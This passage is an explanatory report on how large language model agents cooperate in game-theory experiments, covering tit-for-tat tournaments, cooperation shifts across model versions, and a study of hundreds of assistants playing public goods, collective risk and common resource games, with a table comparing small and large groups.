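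TFT's success still depends on its opponents. In the evolutionary tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), where each round had a 10% chance of being the last, TFT and GTFT became much less effective after a more advanced Gemini model replaced a basic one. The advanced model cooperated with win-stay, lose-shift in 79% of moves and averaged 37.7 points a match, compared with 61% and 29.3 points for the basic model.

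Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since these tests. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash, so results for one model do not reliably predict how its successors will behave.

### Hundreds of assistants in group games

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played group games of 20 rounds. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act selfishly or for the group. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of better-paid users, with occasional mutation. There were three games:

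- **Public goods:** contributions double and the group shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- **Common resource:** players harvest a stock that grows back unless they take too much.

The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Group payoff runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

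| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group payoff, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Group payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, so part of the fall in larger groups comes from the payoffs. Retaliation also becomes less precise as groups grow, as it does for the threshold versions of tit-for-tat. In tests with groups of four, the group-minded strategies from Claude and GPT behaved most like a rule of contributing if at least one other player had, while those from Gemini behaved most like a rule of contributing only if all three others had.

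Willis and colleagues think small groups did better in two of the games because some, by chance, contained only group-minded players and earned enough to be copied. Groups of 64 almost never contain only such players. The exact shares changed with the strength of selection, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.
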